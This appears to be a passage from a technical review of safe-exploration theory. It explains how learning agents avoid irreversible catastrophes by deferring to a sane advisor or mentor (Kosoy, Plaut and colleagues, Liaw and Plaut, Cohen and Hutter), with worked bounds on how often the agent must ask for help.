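Kosoy's agent also keeps a list of possible worlds, but it learns from an advisor which actions are safe. The advisor has to be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and in every state has at least a small probability ε of taking the best long-term action. A sane advisor may still act quite badly. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor that acts at random can be sane.

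The agent regularly picks a possible world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that world. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in each world it has not ruled out. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates and learns from what the advisor does. On the control panel with 21 buttons, an agent that saw the advisor press the last button would know that the button was harmless.

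To avoid asking for ever, the agent drops any world whose probability falls below a threshold η. With N worlds on the list, the risk of dropping the true one is at most η(N − 1). Every delegation provides a minimum amount of information, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to

ln N/(ηε).

Suppose there are 10 worlds, a few possible actions, and ε = 0.1. With η = 0.01, the agent delegates about 2,300 times and has a risk of up to 9% of dropping the true world. With η = 0.001, the maximum risk falls to 0.9%, but delegations rise to about 23,000. The theorem also includes an unspecified constant factor, which these figures omit. If η is set according to how far ahead the agent plans, a horizon 16 times as long needs only about twice as many delegations, and the regret per step halves.

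Kosoy's proof requires a finite number of states and a finite list of possible worlds that includes the true one. The bound on regret grows roughly as the length of the list to the power 1.5, so a list ten times as long makes the bound about 32 times looser. A real robot almost never encounters exactly the same state twice, and nobody could list every world it might be in.

Plaut and several colleagues have worked on an alternative that doesn't need such a list. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* judges an agent by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The aim is therefore for the agent's total risk to approach the mentor's as the number of steps T grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help on a shrinking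 share of those steps.

To apply an answer to a new situation, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. Taking the action that the mentor chose in a situation x′ when the agent is really in x reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the line consists of 20,000 short sections, each with its own correct action. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns nothing about at least 95% of the sections and has to guess there. With L = 1, a wrong guess adds a risk of only about one in 80,000 on average, but roughly 475,000 wrong guesses leave it a 0.3% chance of survival. The mentor would have survived for certain.

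The paper proves that this can happen to any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, even if the agent knows L and all the situations in advance. An agent can avoid it if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. For some classes, the situations must also not concentrate too heavily in a few places. The algorithm predicts the mentor's action and follows the prediction if the mentor has taken the same action in a situation close enough to the present one. Otherwise it asks for help. It also sometimes asks at random to improve its predictions. The simplicity of the policy class limits the number of wrong predictions, and the distance check limits the harm from each one.

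Plaut and colleagues extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in a world with traps. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but follows a separate path, so the agent fails if it enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven. They say their theorem may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded, high-stakes environment without resets.

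The number of questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows this quantity for a million steps, ignoring the other factors in the bound, which can be large.

| Dimensions | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 3 | 178,000 | 18% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

With 10 dimensions, an agent would need about 4 million times as many steps to halve the share of steps at which it asks for help. The latent state in the Skittles experiment had more than 98,000 dimensions, so an agent that measured distances in that space would ask for help at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

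### Smoothness and a known safe start

An agent without a mentor can start in a situation it knows to be safe and assume that risk changes gradually from there. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that already has a policy for familiar situations. At each step, it can follow this policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit.

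The agent knows that its policy earns some reward in the most familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from there. If L is 2, the policy cannot lose more than 6 at a distance of 3. This limits the harm from nearby mistakes, so the agent can learn from them. The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in any part of that region where results have already been harmful. The trusted region is larger for agents that will run for longer. If the situations come independently from one fixed source, the average regret per step falls to zero.

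Liaw and Plaut also proved that some caution of this kind is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always tries its policy at the first opportunity can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is far from the familiar one, caution cannot help the agent learn. The agent cannot find out whether its policy would succeed or fail without risking too large a loss, so it has to keep doing nothing.

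A sudden cliff makes the assumption useless. Suppose the reward is 1 up to an edge at x = 2 and −99 beyond it. The reward falls by 100 between x = 1.99 and x = 2.01, so L would have to be at least 5,000, and if the edge is perfectly sharp, no finite L is large enough. With L = 5,000, the agent could be sure of avoiding a loss only within 0.0002 of a place where it knows the reward is 1, so it would learn almost nothing. If its designers had assumed L = 2 after observing many gentle slopes, the agent could go over the edge after calculating a maximum loss of about 3.

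The guarantees for asking about unfamiliar situations have the same weakness. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on X-rays, where a 3.1 mm spot usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3 mm one. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they write, a better description of the images would represent the two spots as very different. The theorem would then still hold, but someone would have to know about the jump to choose that description. Their algorithm needs only the distances between situations, not the full description, but those distances must be exactly right. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. An ensemble of world models is a rough substitute, and it can miss a change as simple as a slippery floor.

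### When the mentor does not know the danger either

All the methods that ask for help seem to depend on the mentor recognising a danger that nobody has encountered before. Cohen and Hutter accept that this is a problem for systems where a person watches the agent and steps in, as in the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues. The person may not realise that a strange series of actions is leading to disaster.

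They reply that their own mentor only has to act and never has to judge the agent's actions. People avoid many disasters simply because they would never do anything elaborate enough to cause them. Someone tidying a chemistry laboratory is very unlikely to mix six particular substances in the one order that produces a poisonous gas, even if they don't know about the gas. An agent that leaves all new kinds of action to this person will not produce the gas either. Kosoy's sane advisor has the same role, since it has to avoid traps but doesn't have to identify them.

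This reply works well for disasters that take unusual behaviour to cause, which probably include many that a powerful and inventive agent might bring about. It is much weaker when ordinary behaviour is enough. A human driver would also mistake the liquid that burns under a lidar for water and drive through it. Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows for this, because it guarantees only that the agent will not be the first to cause the event. Plaut's guarantees likewise ensure only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* says that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

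The mentor also has to be safe in whatever situation the agent hands over. A good pilot may not be able to recover an aircraft from a position no human pilot would have put it in. Kosoy's definition requires the advisor to be sane in every state, including states the advisor would never have reached alone.

Kosoy relaxed this requirement for emergencies that a human cannot end without help. In *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a state is dangerous if a catastrophe is approaching and every delay makes it more likely. The advisor has to be sane only in the safe states and may lose some long-term value in the dangerous ones. According to *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the agent can then deal with catastrophes that its advisor could not. The agent still needs a list of possible worlds that includes the true one, so some model on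 the list must already describe how the catastrophe unfolds.
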